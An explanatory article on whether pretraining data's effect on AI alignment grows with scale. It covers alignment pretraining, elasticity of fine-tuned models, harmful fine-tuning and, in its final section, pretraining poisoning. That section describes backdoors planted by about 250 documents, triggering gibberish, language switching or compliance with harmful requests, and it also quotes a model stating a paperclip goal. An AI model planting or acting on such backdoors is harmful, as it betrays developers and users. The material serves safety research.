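# Does the effect of pretraining data on AI alignment grow with scale?

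## What it means for a pretraining effect to grow with scale

A large language model is a neural network that predicts text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. The first and usually longest stage of its training, pretraining, uses billions or trillions of tokens from web pages, books and code. Some of this text is about artificial intelligence (AI), including science fiction in which machines turn on their makers, news reports, and research papers on deceptive AI systems. If this material affects how the finished model behaves, developers could make models safer by adding, removing or rewriting parts of it. The aim of such work is alignment, meaning that a model acts as its developers and users intend, even when a harmful action would serve some other goal.

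Most experiments of this kind use models far smaller than the ones the public uses. Whether their results apply to larger models depends on how the effect changes with scale. Scale here means the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the network), the amount of pretraining data, and the amount of computation used for training after pretraining. No published study appears to vary all three together.

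### From pretraining to an assistant

Pretraining produces a base model by adjusting the model's parameters so that, given the beginning of a document, it assigns a higher probability to the actual next token. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) compares the base model to an author. To continue a story about two colleagues who want the same job, the model has to represent what each of them wants. Given a transcript of a user talking to an AI assistant, it writes the assistant's lines as it would any other character's.

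Later stages shape that character. In midtraining, the model still learns to predict text, but from a smaller set of selected or synthetic documents. Post-training is everything after that. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the model learns to imitate example conversations or task solutions. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) uses pairs of answers and makes the preferred one more likely. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), the model attempts tasks such as mathematics problems, and training strengthens whatever led to answers that pass an automatic check.

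*Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) documents all of these stages for a family of open models. Pretraining used up to 5.9 trillion tokens and midtraining 100 billion, followed by a short stage on long documents and then SFT, DPO and RLVR. For the 32-billion-parameter model, base training lasted about 47 days and post-training about 9. The difference in data is much larger. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) puts post-training for the Olmo 3 family at 45 billion tokens, less than 1% of the total.

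*Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) lowered the misalignment of 6.9-billion-parameter models by pretraining them on documents about well-behaved AI. It defines the alignment prior, which a base model brings to post-training, as the distribution of aligned and misaligned behaviours that the model draws on when a prompt asks it to act as a given character. To estimate this prior, a researcher tells the model that it is an AI assistant, describes a situation with one aligned and one misaligned action, and repeats this over many situations. The share of misaligned choices is the misalignment rate. This rate depends on the character as well as the model, since the same base model would choose differently if the prompt cast it as a villain.

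A finished assistant can also show traces of its pretraining. Marks and colleagues started the private reasoning of Claude Opus 4, an Anthropic model, with a few words about not revealing a secret goal, and let the model continue. It wrote that its goal was to make paperclips, a stock example in writing about AI takeover. Marks and colleagues find it extremely implausible that anything in post-training encouraged this goal.

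### Scaling laws and the Chinchilla ratio

A scaling law is a fitted formula that predicts how some measured quantity changes with model size, data or compute. The usual form is a power law. Held, Hall and colleagues (2025), in *Relative Scaling Laws for LLMs*, write it as

E(F) = αF^(−β)

where E is the error, F is the scale, α sets the starting level and β the rate of improvement. Each tenfold increase in F divides the error by the same factor, 10^β. With β = 0.1, for instance, the error falls by about a fifth every time.

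For pretraining, the quantity on the left is the loss, a measure of how badly the model predicts text. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained over 400 models and fitted

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

Here N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. E is now the loss that would remain even with a perfect model of the text, and the other two terms are the penalties for a finite network and finite data. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, found that the original fit had stopped too early and re-estimated it, with E = 1.82, A = 482, α = 0.348, B = 2,085 and β = 0.366. With those values, a model of 7 billion parameters trained on 140 billion tokens has a predicted loss of about 2.17, of which 0.18 comes from the finite network and 0.17 from the finite data. Ten times as many parameters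 and tokens would lower each penalty to about 0.08 and the loss to 1.97.

Training compute is roughly 6 × N × D, so a fixed budget forces a choice between a larger model and more text. Hoffmann and colleagues concluded that model size and training data should grow in equal proportion. They tested this with Chinchilla, which outperformed the four times larger Gopher on the same compute. Chinchilla has 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, or 20 tokens per parameter, and models near this ratio are called Chinchilla-optimal. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) shows that the ratio stays nearly constant across budgets because α and β are nearly equal.

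Developers now train models on far more tokens per parameter than is compute-optimal. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains that they do this because a small model trained for longer costs less to run afterwards. A table compiled by the research organisation Epoch AI lists Llama 3-70B at 214 tokens per parameter and EXAONE 4.0 32B at 437.5. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* estimates that the ratio of data to active parameters in models with downloadable weights has grown 3.1-fold a year since 2022.

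If every model in a study gets 20 tokens per parameter, size and data increase together, and the study cannot separate their effects. Holding the data fixed creates a different problem, because larger models then get fewer tokens per parameter. The Pythia research models, for example, were all trained on the same 300 billion tokens. That is about 21,000 tokens per parameter for the 14-million-parameter model and about 107 for the 2.8-billion-parameter model.

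A falling loss doesn't show whether a model is becoming more or less aligned, because a larger model predicts all kinds of text better, including text about scheming machines. Held and colleagues found that, during pretraining, clusters of AI risk behaviour related to capability and influence increased with compute, while adversarial clusters did not.

### What Tice and colleagues left open

Tice and colleagues studied models of one size, orders of magnitude smaller than the largest commercial models. They did not know how the effect of safety data changes with model size and dataset size, and left the question to future work. They took earlier research on fine-tuned models that drift back towards their pretraining behaviour as a sign that the effect grows, but that research did not test safety data added during pretraining.

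They also asked whether a fixed amount of data is enough to influence the alignment prior. They cite the poisoning experiments of Souly and colleagues (2025), in which about 250 documents could plant a hidden behaviour at every model size tested. A broad disposition may not work like a planted response to a trigger.

They leave open whether the benefit survives much more post-training compute. They post-trained with SFT on about 4 billion tokens and then DPO, without reinforcement learning. Marks and colleagues expect that a massive increase in post-training would make finished models less similar to their base models and leave more room for behaviour that does not come from pretrained characters. They add that post-training grew substantially in 2025, but their impression is that comparing models to an author's characters became no less useful as a guide. This impression is weak evidence,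 partly because it comes from people who find the comparison useful.

### Total, count and share

"More data" can mean more pretraining tokens in total, more inserted documents, or inserted documents making up a larger share of the total. As the total grows, an experimenter can hold either the number of inserted documents or their share constant, but not both.

Tice and colleagues added about 5 billion tokens of synthetic documents (texts written by other models) to 500 billion tokens of web text, a share of about 1%. The table shows the same dose for the larger datasets of Olmo 3 and Llama 3-70B.

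| Pretraining tokens | Share, if the inserted text stays at 5 billion tokens | Inserted tokens needed for a 1% share |
|---|---|---|
| 500 billion | 1% | 5 billion |
| 5.9 trillion | 0.08% | 59 billion |
| 15 trillion | 0.03% | 150 billion |

The two policies differ by a factor of 30 at the largest size. The synthetic documents averaged about 740 tokens, so filling 1% of 15 trillion tokens would take about 200 million documents.

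If a fixed number of documents is enough to produce the effect, a developer can write one set and reuse it as models grow, and an attacker who plants harmful pages on the web needs no more of them for a large model than for a small one. If the effect depends instead on the documents' share of the training data, both the developer and the attacker need more documents as the dataset grows.

Even the share of inserted data is an incomplete measure when model size also changes, because it doesn't determine the number of inserted tokens per parameter. A 1% share is 0.2 inserted tokens per parameter at the Chinchilla ratio of training tokens to parameters and about 2 at Llama 3-70B's ratio, so two studies that both report a 1% dose could differ tenfold on this measure.

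### Percentage points and odds

Whether an effect grows also depends on the measure. In a hypothetical example, adding documents about well-behaved AI lowers a small model's misalignment rate from 50% to 40% and a large model's from 10% to 5%. The effect shrinks with size in percentage points, from 10 to 5, but grows as a share of the original rate, from 20% to 50%.

The effect instead grows with scale when measured by odds, which are the probability of an event divided by the probability that it does not happen. For the small model, the odds fall from 1 (50 to 50) to 0.67 (40 to 60), an odds ratio of 0.67. For the large model, they fall from 0.11 to 0.053, an odds ratio of 0.47. The large model's ratio is further below 1, which means a stronger reduction.

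The conflict arises because a rate cannot go below zero. A model that starts at 10% can fall by at most 10 points. If the documents halved the odds at every size, a model at 50% would fall by about 17 points and a model at 10% by fewer than 5. Measured in points, this constant effect on the odds would appear to shrink as models improve.

Percentage points suit a developer who wants to know how many misaligned actions the documents prevent, and odds suit a researcher who wants to know how strongly the documents shift the model's tendency to take them. It is safest to report the rates with and without the intervention at every model size, so that readers can compute either measure.

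Held and colleagues prefer to track a gap across scales by dividing one error by another. They fit this ratio as a power law in compute, γF^Δβ, so the ratio rises with compute if Δβ is positive and falls if it is negative. In the invented example, the plain ratio of the two rates falls from 0.8 to 0.5. If the large model used 100 times the compute, Δβ would be about −0.10. Two models are far too few for such a fit, and Held and colleagues interpret Δβ only when its sign is statistically significant.

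The choice of measure can reverse a scaling trend, as it did in experiments on adversarial robustness. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (Canale, 2026) reanalysed experiments in which researchers had trained Pythia models as spam classifiers and then hardened them against adversarial attacks. The compute needed to bring the attack success rate down to 10% grew with model size as N^0.60, so a model ten times larger needed about four times as much. The number of training examples needed fell as N^(−0.42), so the same larger model needed a little over a third as many. Larger models learned from fewer examples, but each example took more compute to process. The experiments tested classifiers and training after pretraining, so they are not evidence about pretraining data. They also gave smaller models more rounds of training, which Canale thinks probably biased the compute exponent downward.

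### Dose, installation and persistence

A dose-response curve plots a model's behaviour against the amount of inserted data (the dose), with model size and everything else held fixed. The curve may stay flat until some threshold, then climb, then level off. A larger model may respond to fewer documents, or it may respond more strongly at high doses. A study that tests only one high dose, where every model's curve has levelled off, would miss a larger model's greater sensitivity to small doses. The comparison also depends on whether the dose is measured as a number of documents or as a share of the training data. If larger models are trained on more data, a curve that stays the same across model sizes when plotted by number will shift when plotted by share.

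The effect of pretraining data also depends on when it is measured. Installation is the change that the added documents produce in the base model, and persistence is how much of that change remains after further training. One can grow with scale while the other shrinks. In another invented example, a small base model chooses the misaligned action 50% of the time without the added documents and 20% of the time with them. After identical post-training, the rates are 30% and 20%. The effect has shrunk from 30 percentage points to 10 even though the rate for the model trained on the documents hasn't changed, so a test of persistence needs a comparison model that had the same later training but not the documents. For a larger model, the rates are 50% and 30% before post-training and 30% and 15% after it. The documents have a smaller effect on the larger base model (20 points rather than 30), but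 more of that effect remains after post-training (15 points rather than 10).

Measuring persistence after one fixed amount of post-training again gives only a single point. Answering Tice and colleagues' question about much more post-training requires measuring persistence after several amounts, in both treated and untreated models and ideally at more than one model size.

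## Do larger models return more readily to their pretraining behaviour?

A small amount of further training can undo much of a model's safety training. Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Resist Alignment*, attribute this to elasticity, the tendency of a fine-tuned model to return to its pretraining behaviour when someone trains it further. They report that elasticity increases with model size and with the amount of pretraining data. Tice and colleagues interpret such research as a sign that safety data in pretraining matters more at larger scales.

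Elasticity has two parts. Resistance is the tendency of a pretrained model to keep its original behaviour during alignment training. Rebound is the tendency of an aligned model to move quickly back towards that behaviour when it is trained further in the opposite direction. Ji and colleagues expect models with more alignment training to rebound faster. They support these ideas with a mathematical argument and experiments on fine-tuned models.

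### Training as compression

A language model can also compress text. If it assigns probability p to the token that actually comes next, an encoder can store that token in −log₂ p bits. A token with probability 1/2 takes 1 bit, and a token with probability 1/16 takes 4. Training lowers the average number of bits per token, so a model that predicts a text better compresses it into fewer bits.

Ji and colleagues treat the whole of a model's training as the compression of one combined dataset. It consists of a large pretraining set D₁, a small alignment set D₂ and an even smaller set D₃ for later fine-tuning. They represent each dataset as a tree that branches at every token, where the weight of a branch is the share of texts that follow it. A finite model learns only the top layers of the tree, and they assume that a larger model learns more layers. In the combined tree, each branch weight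 is an average over the datasets in proportion to their sizes:

p = (|D₁|p₁ + |D₂|p₂ + |D₃|p₃) / (|D₁| + |D₂| + |D₃|)

A dataset's compression rate is the length of its text after the encoder compresses it using these combined weights, divided by the original length. To compare datasets, Ji and colleagues subtract this rate from log M, where M is the number of end points in the dataset's tree, and call the result the normalised compression rate.

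Their main result, Theorem 3.2, concerns what happens to the normalised rates γ₁ and γ₂ of the pretraining and alignment data as D₃ grows. It uses two ratios, k = |D₁|/|D₂| and l = |D₃|/|D₂|. When k is very large and l very small,

dγ₂/dl = Θ(k · dγ₁/dl)

where Θ means "equal up to a constant factor". Further fine-tuning therefore changes the compression of the alignment data roughly k times as much as that of the pretraining data. With a trillion tokens of pretraining data and a billion tokens of alignment data, k is 1,000.

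Ji and colleagues compare this to two springs joined end to end. The same force acts on both, so the stiffer spring stretches less. Stiffness corresponds to dataset size, and stretch corresponds to the change in distance between the model's output distribution and the dataset's.

### A worked example

Suppose the pretraining data contains 100,000 passages in which someone makes a harmful request, and the other party refuses in 10% of them. The alignment data contains 1,000 such requests, all refused, so k is 100. The combined data has 11,000 refusals in 101,000 requests, and a model that compresses it perfectly refuses 10.9% of the time. Encoding each alignment example then takes about 3.2 bits.

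Adding 100 examples in which the other party complies lowers the refusal rate slightly, to 10.88%. An alignment example then takes 0.0014 more bits to encode than before, while an average pretraining passage takes 0.000014 fewer. The change is about 100 times as large for the alignment data, as the theorem predicts.

The code lengths for D₁ and D₂ change in opposite directions, as they always must when D₃ is small enough. The combined weights give the shortest total code for the two datasets, so a tiny shift in the weights leaves that total unchanged to first order, and any increase for one dataset must balance a decrease for the other. This argument gives the factor k without assuming, as the published proof does, that the branch weights follow a Pareto distribution (one in which a few values are very large). Ji and colleagues name that assumption as the main limitation of their theory.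 Their theorem also gives both changes the same sign, which contradicts this balance, so its ratio is more reliable than its signs.

The example also shows that the theorem implies little about scale. With ten times as many pretraining passages, k rises to 1,000, but each alignment example needs only 0.00014 extra bits, down from 0.0014. In the published proof's formulas, the change for the alignment data also shrinks roughly as 1/k. More pretraining data therefore makes the alignment data more fragile relative to the pretraining data, but not in absolute terms. The theorem does not include the number of parameters.

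A larger difficulty is that the theorem describes a model that has already found the best compromise between all its data, which a model in the middle of fine-tuning has not done. In the example, the model is trained on all the data together and refuses only 10.9% of harmful requests, because the 1,000 alignment examples hardly affect the average. In practice, developers train on alignment data last, when it can change behaviour far more than its share of the total would suggest. A model can also learn to behave differently in a chat with a user than in a web page.

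### Tests of resistance and rebound

To test resistance, Ji and colleagues fine-tuned base models on a dataset split into three equal parts and saved a checkpoint (a copy of the model) after each part. Each checkpoint answered a set of held-out prompts. The team then trained earlier checkpoints on the answers of later ones, called forward alignment, and later checkpoints on the answers of earlier ones, called inverse alignment. If models resist alignment, inverse alignment should be easier and have a lower training loss than forward alignment.

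The table gives the losses for the first and third checkpoints, with inverse alignment before the slash and forward alignment after it.

| Fine-tuning data | Llama2-7B | Llama2-13B | Llama3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca (instructions) | 0.1666 / 0.2346 | 0.1835 / 0.2345 | 0.2341 / 0.2589 |
| TruthfulQA (truthful answers) | 0.2011 / 0.2542 | 0.1825 / 0.2429 | 0.2393 / 0.2898 |
| BeaverTails (safe answers) | 0.2845 / 0.2883 | 0.2464 / 0.2606 | 0.2277 / 0.2709 |

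Inverse alignment had the lower loss in all 27 comparisons, including those between neighbouring checkpoints, although the smallest gap was only 0.0002. But the loss also depends on how predictable the target answers are, and answers from a later checkpoint may be harder to predict. The gap showed no clear trend with size in the two Llama 2 models. From 7 to 13 billion parameters, it grew on TruthfulQA and BeaverTails but shrank on Alpaca.

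Ji and colleagues tested rebound in Gemma-2B and Llama2-7B on two tasks, continuing IMDb film reviews in a positive tone and giving safe answers to BeaverTails prompts. They first fine-tuned each model on 1,000, 2,000, 5,000 or 10,000 positive or safe examples, then on 100 to 2,000 negative or unsafe ones. Models trained on more positive or safe examples started with higher scores, but their scores fell faster and ended lower than those of the other models. The decline then slowed. They attribute the fast phase to rebound and the slow phase to resistance, since by then the model is close to its pretraining behaviour.

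The second phase of training pushed the models directly towards negative or unsafe text, so the test can't distinguish a return to pretraining behaviour from simply learning the new data. Only a decline down to the base model's score could count as a return. If the models were returning to a shared starting point, the curves for different amounts of positive training would also converge, but that doesn't explain why they cross.

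### Later tests of rebound

Huang, Chen and Dong (2026), in *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning*, repeated the test on Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-2B and Qwen3-8B. Behaviour returned quickly to its baseline however long the first round of fine-tuning had lasted. This also fits the finding that models with more positive training fall faster, because they start further from the baseline. The effect also held for models that Huang and colleagues had first made misaligned, where a few steps of training on benign answers removed most of the misalignment.

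They explain this without referring to the size of the pretraining dataset. In the simplest version of their theory, the rebound force is

R = −S·c₊ + (1 − S)·c₋

where S is the probability of an aligned answer, and c₊ and c₋ measure how concentrated the model's aligned and misaligned answers are on a few possibilities. If both concentrations are 0.5, a model with S = 0.9 has a force of −0.4, towards less alignment, and a model with S = 0.1 has a force of +0.4. A model near either extreme therefore tends to move back towards the middle, whatever it read in pretraining.

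The theory predicts that alignment training on less varied answers produces a stronger rebound. Huang and colleagues tested this with four versions of a safety dataset, ranging from a fixed template to answers in many styles. Models trained on the narrower versions lost their safety faster, even when the second round of training used ordinary instructions unrelated to safety. That is better evidence of rebound than a loss of safety after training on unsafe answers. They did not vary model size within a family, so the results do not show how scale affects rebound.

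Huang and colleagues' measurements also suggest that a model can return to its baseline behaviour without fully returning to the base model. They trained Gemma-2-2B on safe answers, then reversed the training until its safety score matched the baseline. In one run with 1,024 steps of safety training, the safe answers were still more likely after the reversal than in the base model, with an average log-probability per token of −1.041 compared with −1.376. More steps of safety training generally left a larger difference. They consider this compatible with elasticity, but a pull towards pretraining alone does not explain it.

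*Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (Bach, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) provides more direct evidence of a pull towards pretraining. Bach and colleagues fine-tuned two aligned models on 3,000 harmless instructions, choosing either examples that produced large parameter updates or examples that produced moderate ones. The large-update examples left each model's output distribution closer to that of the pretrained model, at a distance of 0.51 compared with 0.68 for LLaMA-3.1-8B, and 0.14 compared with 0.18 for Qwen-2.5-7B. The models trained on these examples were also less safe. For Qwen, attempts to elicit harmful answers succeeded 18.4% of the time, compared with 5.8% after training on the moderate examples. However, random examples gave distances close to those of the large-update examples, and Bach and colleagues did not test whether the pull depends on model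 size.

### The scale tests

Ji and colleagues repeated the rebound experiment on Qwen models with 0.5, 4 and 7 billion parameters. On both tasks, the larger models' scores fell faster at first and more slowly afterwards. Ji and colleagues used released models, so they did not control the pretraining. Three sizes in one family are also too few to fit a scaling law, and they did not fit a rate of decline.

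Ji and colleagues found the same trend on IMDb when they used DPO for the negative training, and again when they trained on negative reviews first. A 72-billion-parameter Qwen model also showed elasticity. They present this result as evidence that elasticity exists at that size, not as a measurement of how much stronger it is than in smaller models.

The experiments on the amount of pretraining data used checkpoints of TinyLlama, a model with 1.1 billion parameters. The main experiment compared checkpoints trained on 2.0, 2.5 and 3.0 trillion tokens. With more pretraining, the initial decline was again faster and the later decline slower. An additional experiment on checkpoints at 0.1, 0.5 and 1.0 trillion tokens showed the same trend but tested only film reviews, so the evidence on safety covers only a 1.5-fold range of pretraining data.

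Even within that range, the later checkpoints had been trained on hardly any new text. *TinyLlama* (Zhang, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) reports a training set of about 950 billion tokens, repeated roughly three times. The model had already completed two passes by 2.0 trillion tokens. The comparison is thus between models trained on about two and three passes over the same text, and it may not apply to a developer who trains on more distinct text.

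The learning rate, which sets the size of each parameter update, also changed, declining along a curve from 4 × 10⁻⁴ to 4 × 10⁻⁵. On that schedule it would have been about 1.3 × 10⁻⁴ at 2.0 trillion tokens, more than three times its final value. Zhang and colleagues later found faults in this version's scheduler and data loading, so the actual values may have differed.

### Faster return or faster learning

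Larger models may simply learn the negative data faster. This would also make their scores fall steeply at first and then level off as they approached the behaviour in the new data. The reversed experiment does not rule this out, since they would learn from positive reviews faster as well.

Bowen, Murphy and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs*, provide evidence for this explanation from a much wider range of models. They fine-tuned 24 models from eight families, with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters, on 5,000 examples, up to 2% of them harmful. Larger models generally learned more of the harmful behaviour. On scores from 0 to 1, the coefficient on the logarithm of parameter count after five passes through the data was 0.063 for answering harmful requests and 0.040 for a political bias, both statistically significant. The trend for a backdoor in code was also positive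 but not significant. In the Gemma 2 family, however, larger models were less affected.

Bowen and colleagues suggest two possible reasons for the general pattern. Larger models may need fewer examples to learn anything, or safety training may be easier to remove from them. The result on political bias favours faster learning, because acquiring a new bias does not require removing safety training. They propose separating the two explanations by checking whether the trend with size is stronger for harmful than for benign behaviour. The Qwen experiments do not include this comparison.

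Earlier work on poisoned fine-tuning data suggests that larger models do not resist fine-tuning more strongly. In *Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning* (2023), 100 examples that associated the phrase "this talentless actor" with praise were enough to override what the model had learned about the phrase in pretraining. In some settings, larger models made such changes faster. In one of these experiments, described by Bowen and colleagues, a 770-million-parameter model misclassified 40% of negative documents as positive, while models with 3 and 11 billion parameters misclassified nearly all of them. But in a second experiment, which aimed to degrade performance on other tasks, the 11-billion-parameter model was the least affected.

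The trend may also differ at sizes that Ji and colleagues did not test. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) compares 13 models fine-tuned to write insecure code, a narrow task that can make a model misaligned in unrelated conversations. Larger models became more misaligned, with a correlation of 0.67 between size and the change in misalignment. Models above 200 billion parameters accounted for this correlation, and the smallest models, with 4 and 8 billion, hardly changed. This is more evidence that harmful fine-tuning can affect large models more strongly, but it doesn't show that they are returning to their pretraining behaviour.

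### Longer pretraining makes models easier to disturb

Another possible explanation for the TinyLlama result is that longer training makes a model more sensitive to any later change. In *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) studied checkpoints of OLMo-1B, an open model with about a billion parameters. The base model kept improving as pretraining continued. But after fine-tuning on a dataset of helpful and harmless conversations, the checkpoint trained on 3 trillion tokens scored up to 3% lower than the one trained on 2.3 trillion on AlpacaEval, a test of instruction following, and about 2% lower on ARC, a set of science questions. Overall, its performance fell to the level of a model trained on 1.5 trillion tokens.

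Springer and colleagues call this catastrophic overtraining. In OLMo-1B, it began above about 2.5 trillion tokens. The main TinyLlama experiment, on a model of almost the same size, covered a range of token counts that includes this point. Springer and colleagues did not find the effect in 7-billion-parameter OLMo models trained on up to 3 trillion tokens. Those models were trained on about 430 tokens per parameter, compared with about 3,000 for OLMo-1B, so they might show it with more data.

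To find the cause, they trained small models with 15 to 90 million parameters on 4 to 128 billion tokens, then added random noise of a fixed size to the parameters. The longer a model had trained, the more the noise damaged its predictions of web text. Fine-tuning at a fixed learning rate also did more damage to models that had trained longer. Early in pretraining, the base model improves faster than this sensitivity grows, but later the sensitivity outweighs the improvement.

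This supports only part of the elasticity account. Both studies suggest that further training disturbs a longer-trained model more easily. But Springer and colleagues found that longer-trained models lose more of what they learned in pretraining, whereas the elasticity account predicts that they retain it more strongly. The studies measure different things, and a model could get worse at predicting web text while its tone or safety moves back towards the base model. Even so, greater sensitivity to further training could explain why the later TinyLlama checkpoints declined faster, without any stronger tendency to return to pretraining behaviour.

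Rofin, Varre and Flammarion (2026), in *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining*, attribute much of the sensitivity to the falling learning rate, so the number of tokens may not be the main cause. They examined SmolLM3-3B, whose developers kept the learning rate constant for most of pretraining and lowered it only near the end. Forgetting after fine-tuning and the model's sharpness both rose suddenly at the point where the learning rate began to fall. The researchers estimated sharpness by making small random changes to the model's parameters and measuring how much its predictions changed.

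Rofin and colleagues found that later checkpoints learned new features and lost old ones more readily, but they acknowledge that this evidence is correlational. Springer and colleagues' small models all finished training with a learning rate of zero and still became more sensitive with more tokens, so a difference in the final learning rate cannot be the whole explanation. TinyLlama's training length and learning rate changed together, so we cannot tell how much each contributed.

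### From elasticity to safety data in pretraining

None of these experiments compared a model trained on documents about well-behaved AI with an otherwise identical model that was not. If models do return to their pretraining behaviour, a stronger tendency to do so could be useful when that behaviour is aligned but would be harmful when it is misaligned.

Theorem 3.2 depends only on the size of each dataset, so it gives safety documents no advantage for being part of pretraining. Taken literally, it would make Tice and colleagues' 5 billion tokens of documents the small dataset beside 500 billion tokens of web text, with k equal to 100. The documents would resist change no more than an alignment dataset of the same size, and the later SFT used nearly as much data. With the same documents in 15 trillion tokens of web text, k would rise to 3,000, and their effect would be more fragile relative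 to that of the rest of pretraining.

Ji and colleagues leave the connection between elasticity and scaling laws to future work, including how much data is needed for elasticity and how quickly it grows with the number of parameters. They also did not test models throughout pretraining and alignment, and their experiments used SFT and DPO but not long reinforcement learning. A direct test would take models pretrained with and without safety data and fine-tune them on neutral text. It would also need to measure how quickly each model learns an unrelated behaviour, so that faster learning in larger models is not mistaken for a stronger return to pretraining behaviour.

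## How many poisoned documents are needed as models and datasets grow

The elasticity experiments changed models that had already finished pretraining, whereas data poisoning experiments add a known amount of harmful data during pretraining. In a poisoning attack, someone adds documents to the training data to give the model a behaviour that its developers do not want. The usual aim is a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. Backdoors suit a study of scale because unpoisoned models of every size almost never show the behaviour.

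Earlier pretraining studies assumed that the attacker controls a fixed percentage of the data, such as 0.1%. For a model trained on 260 billion tokens, that is 260 million poisoned tokens. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) instead fixed the number of poisoned documents and let their share of the data shrink as the models grew.

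### The same 250 documents at four model sizes

The team pretrained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters at the Chinchilla ratio of 20 tokens per parameter. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double that amount of data, which makes eight combinations of size and data. For each combination, they did separate runs with 100, 250 and 500 poisoned documents placed at random positions in the data. They repeated each run with three random seeds, for a total of 72 models.

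The backdoor made a model produce gibberish after the trigger. A base model can show this crude behaviour without fine-tuning, so the team could follow it throughout pretraining. They had each model continue 300 held-out passages, with and without the trigger, and compared the perplexity of the results. Perplexity measures how unpredictable a text is. A value of 50 means each token is as hard to guess as a choice among 50 equally likely ones. The team counted an increase of more than 50 as a successful attack.

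The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents, but with 250 the increase exceeded 200 at every model size by the end of training. The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them contain 420,000 tokens. The table shows how small a share of the training data this was.

| Parameters | Training tokens | Share of 250 poisoned documents | Average distance between them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% | 48 million tokens |
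| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.0011% | 160 million tokens |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% | 560 million tokens |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% | 1 billion tokens |

If the share had mattered, the largest model would have needed about 5,400 documents to match the smallest.

Model size and data grow together in this table, each by a factor of almost 22. The runs with half and double the data partly separate their effects, since they cover a fourfold range of data at a fixed model size. They also include a 600-million-parameter model trained on 24 billion tokens and a 2-billion-parameter model trained on 20 billion, which differ mainly in size. The attack worked about equally well in all of these runs, but they don't cover the full range of either size or data with the other held fixed.

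The "near-constant" threshold is also known only roughly. Souly and colleagues tested only three document counts, so the threshold could be anywhere between 100 and 250 at each model size, and could have risen up to 2.5-fold from the smallest model to the largest. If it follows a power law in the number of training tokens, the exponent must be below 0.3. At 15 trillion tokens, the threshold would then be at most about 840 documents, compared with more than 14,000 if it grew in proportion to the data. The training curves suggest even slower growth, because models of different sizes acquired the backdoor after a similar number of poisoned documents. However, 15 trillion tokens is nearly 60 times the size of the largest dataset in the study.

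### Language switching and fine-tuning

Gibberish is a total breakdown of the model's output, so the team also tested a more specific change, a switch from English to German after the trigger. They resumed pretraining Pythia-6.9B from its halfway point and varied the share of poisoned data from 0.1% to 5%. Regardless of that share, models that had seen the same number of poisoned examples had similar attack success rates (the fraction of triggered prompts on which the backdoor appears).

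A related test started from checkpoints trained on 35,000, 71,000 or 142,000 batches of clean text. With the learning rate held fixed, all three reached a high success rate after four fully poisoned batches, so training on four times as much clean text beforehand made no visible difference.

The pattern also held in supervised fine-tuning. The backdoor made Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct comply with harmful requests it would otherwise refuse, and raising the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples hardly changed the number of poisoned examples needed. When the team fine-tuned GPT-3.5-turbo to switch languages, the success rate passed 80% at between 50 and 90 poisoned examples, whether the dataset had 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples.

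For the Llama experiments, an automated search for a simple formula produced

success rate = 0.86 · n^(−0.86^β)

where n is the size of the dataset and β the number of poisoned examples. For a success rate of 80%, this gives about 30 poisoned examples when n is 1,000 and 34 when n is 100,000. The requirement grows roughly as the logarithm of the logarithm of n. The corresponding formula for GPT-3.5-turbo gives 32 and 37, well below the 50 to 90 that the experiments needed, so the slow growth is more credible than the exact numbers. Souly and colleagues caution that many other formulas would fit. Their formula for the Pythia experiments does not depend on dataset size at all.

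The number of poisoned examples an attack needs depends on how the developer trains the model. In GPT-3.5-turbo, raising the learning rate 16-fold cut the number needed for 80% success from 90 to 20. A figure such as 250 therefore applies only to a particular behaviour and training setup.

### Crowded batches and later clean training

During training, a model processes texts in batches and updates its parameters once per batch, which is called a gradient step. The Pythia experiments used batches of 1,024 texts. Souly and colleagues poisoned 10%, 25% or 50% of a batch and inserted such batches at every step, every second step or every fifth step. The model needed more poisoned examples in total when each poisoned batch contained more of them. They suggest that the model has to take a certain number of successive gradient steps on poisoned data.

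Crowding poisoned examples into a few batches can be inefficient. Four fully poisoned batches contain 4,096 poisoned examples but produce only four updates, whereas 250 documents scattered at random in the main experiment would mostly have fallen into different batches. The two experiments planted different behaviours in different models, so comparing 250 with 4,096 only suggests that crowding is inefficient. The results do imply that neither the number of examples nor the number of steps fully determines the outcome, since four updates from fully poisoned batches were enough for one backdoor and 100 scattered documents were too few for another.

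Training on clean text after the poisoning weakened the backdoor. The team took Pythia models whose backdoor worked nearly 100% of the time and trained them on clean text for at least 1,700 more steps. The success rate fell slowly, and the speed depended on how the poison had been mixed in. The team compared only three mixtures and drew no conclusion about the cause. In a model poisoned near the end of pretraining, the backdoor faded roughly logarithmically, quickly at first and then more slowly. But the model soon stopped reacting to phrases that only resembled the trigger, which would make the backdoor harder to find.

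Fine-tuning gave a less durable result. When all the poisoned examples came first, enough clean fine-tuning afterwards reduced the success rate to nearly zero.

### Why the count might stay constant

A distinctive trigger hardly ever occurs in clean text, so more clean text gives the model little direct evidence against the backdoor. The number of updates on poisoned text could therefore determine whether the model learns the backdoor. But the Pythia results show that clean training causes some forgetting, and a larger dataset puts much more clean text between the poisoned documents.

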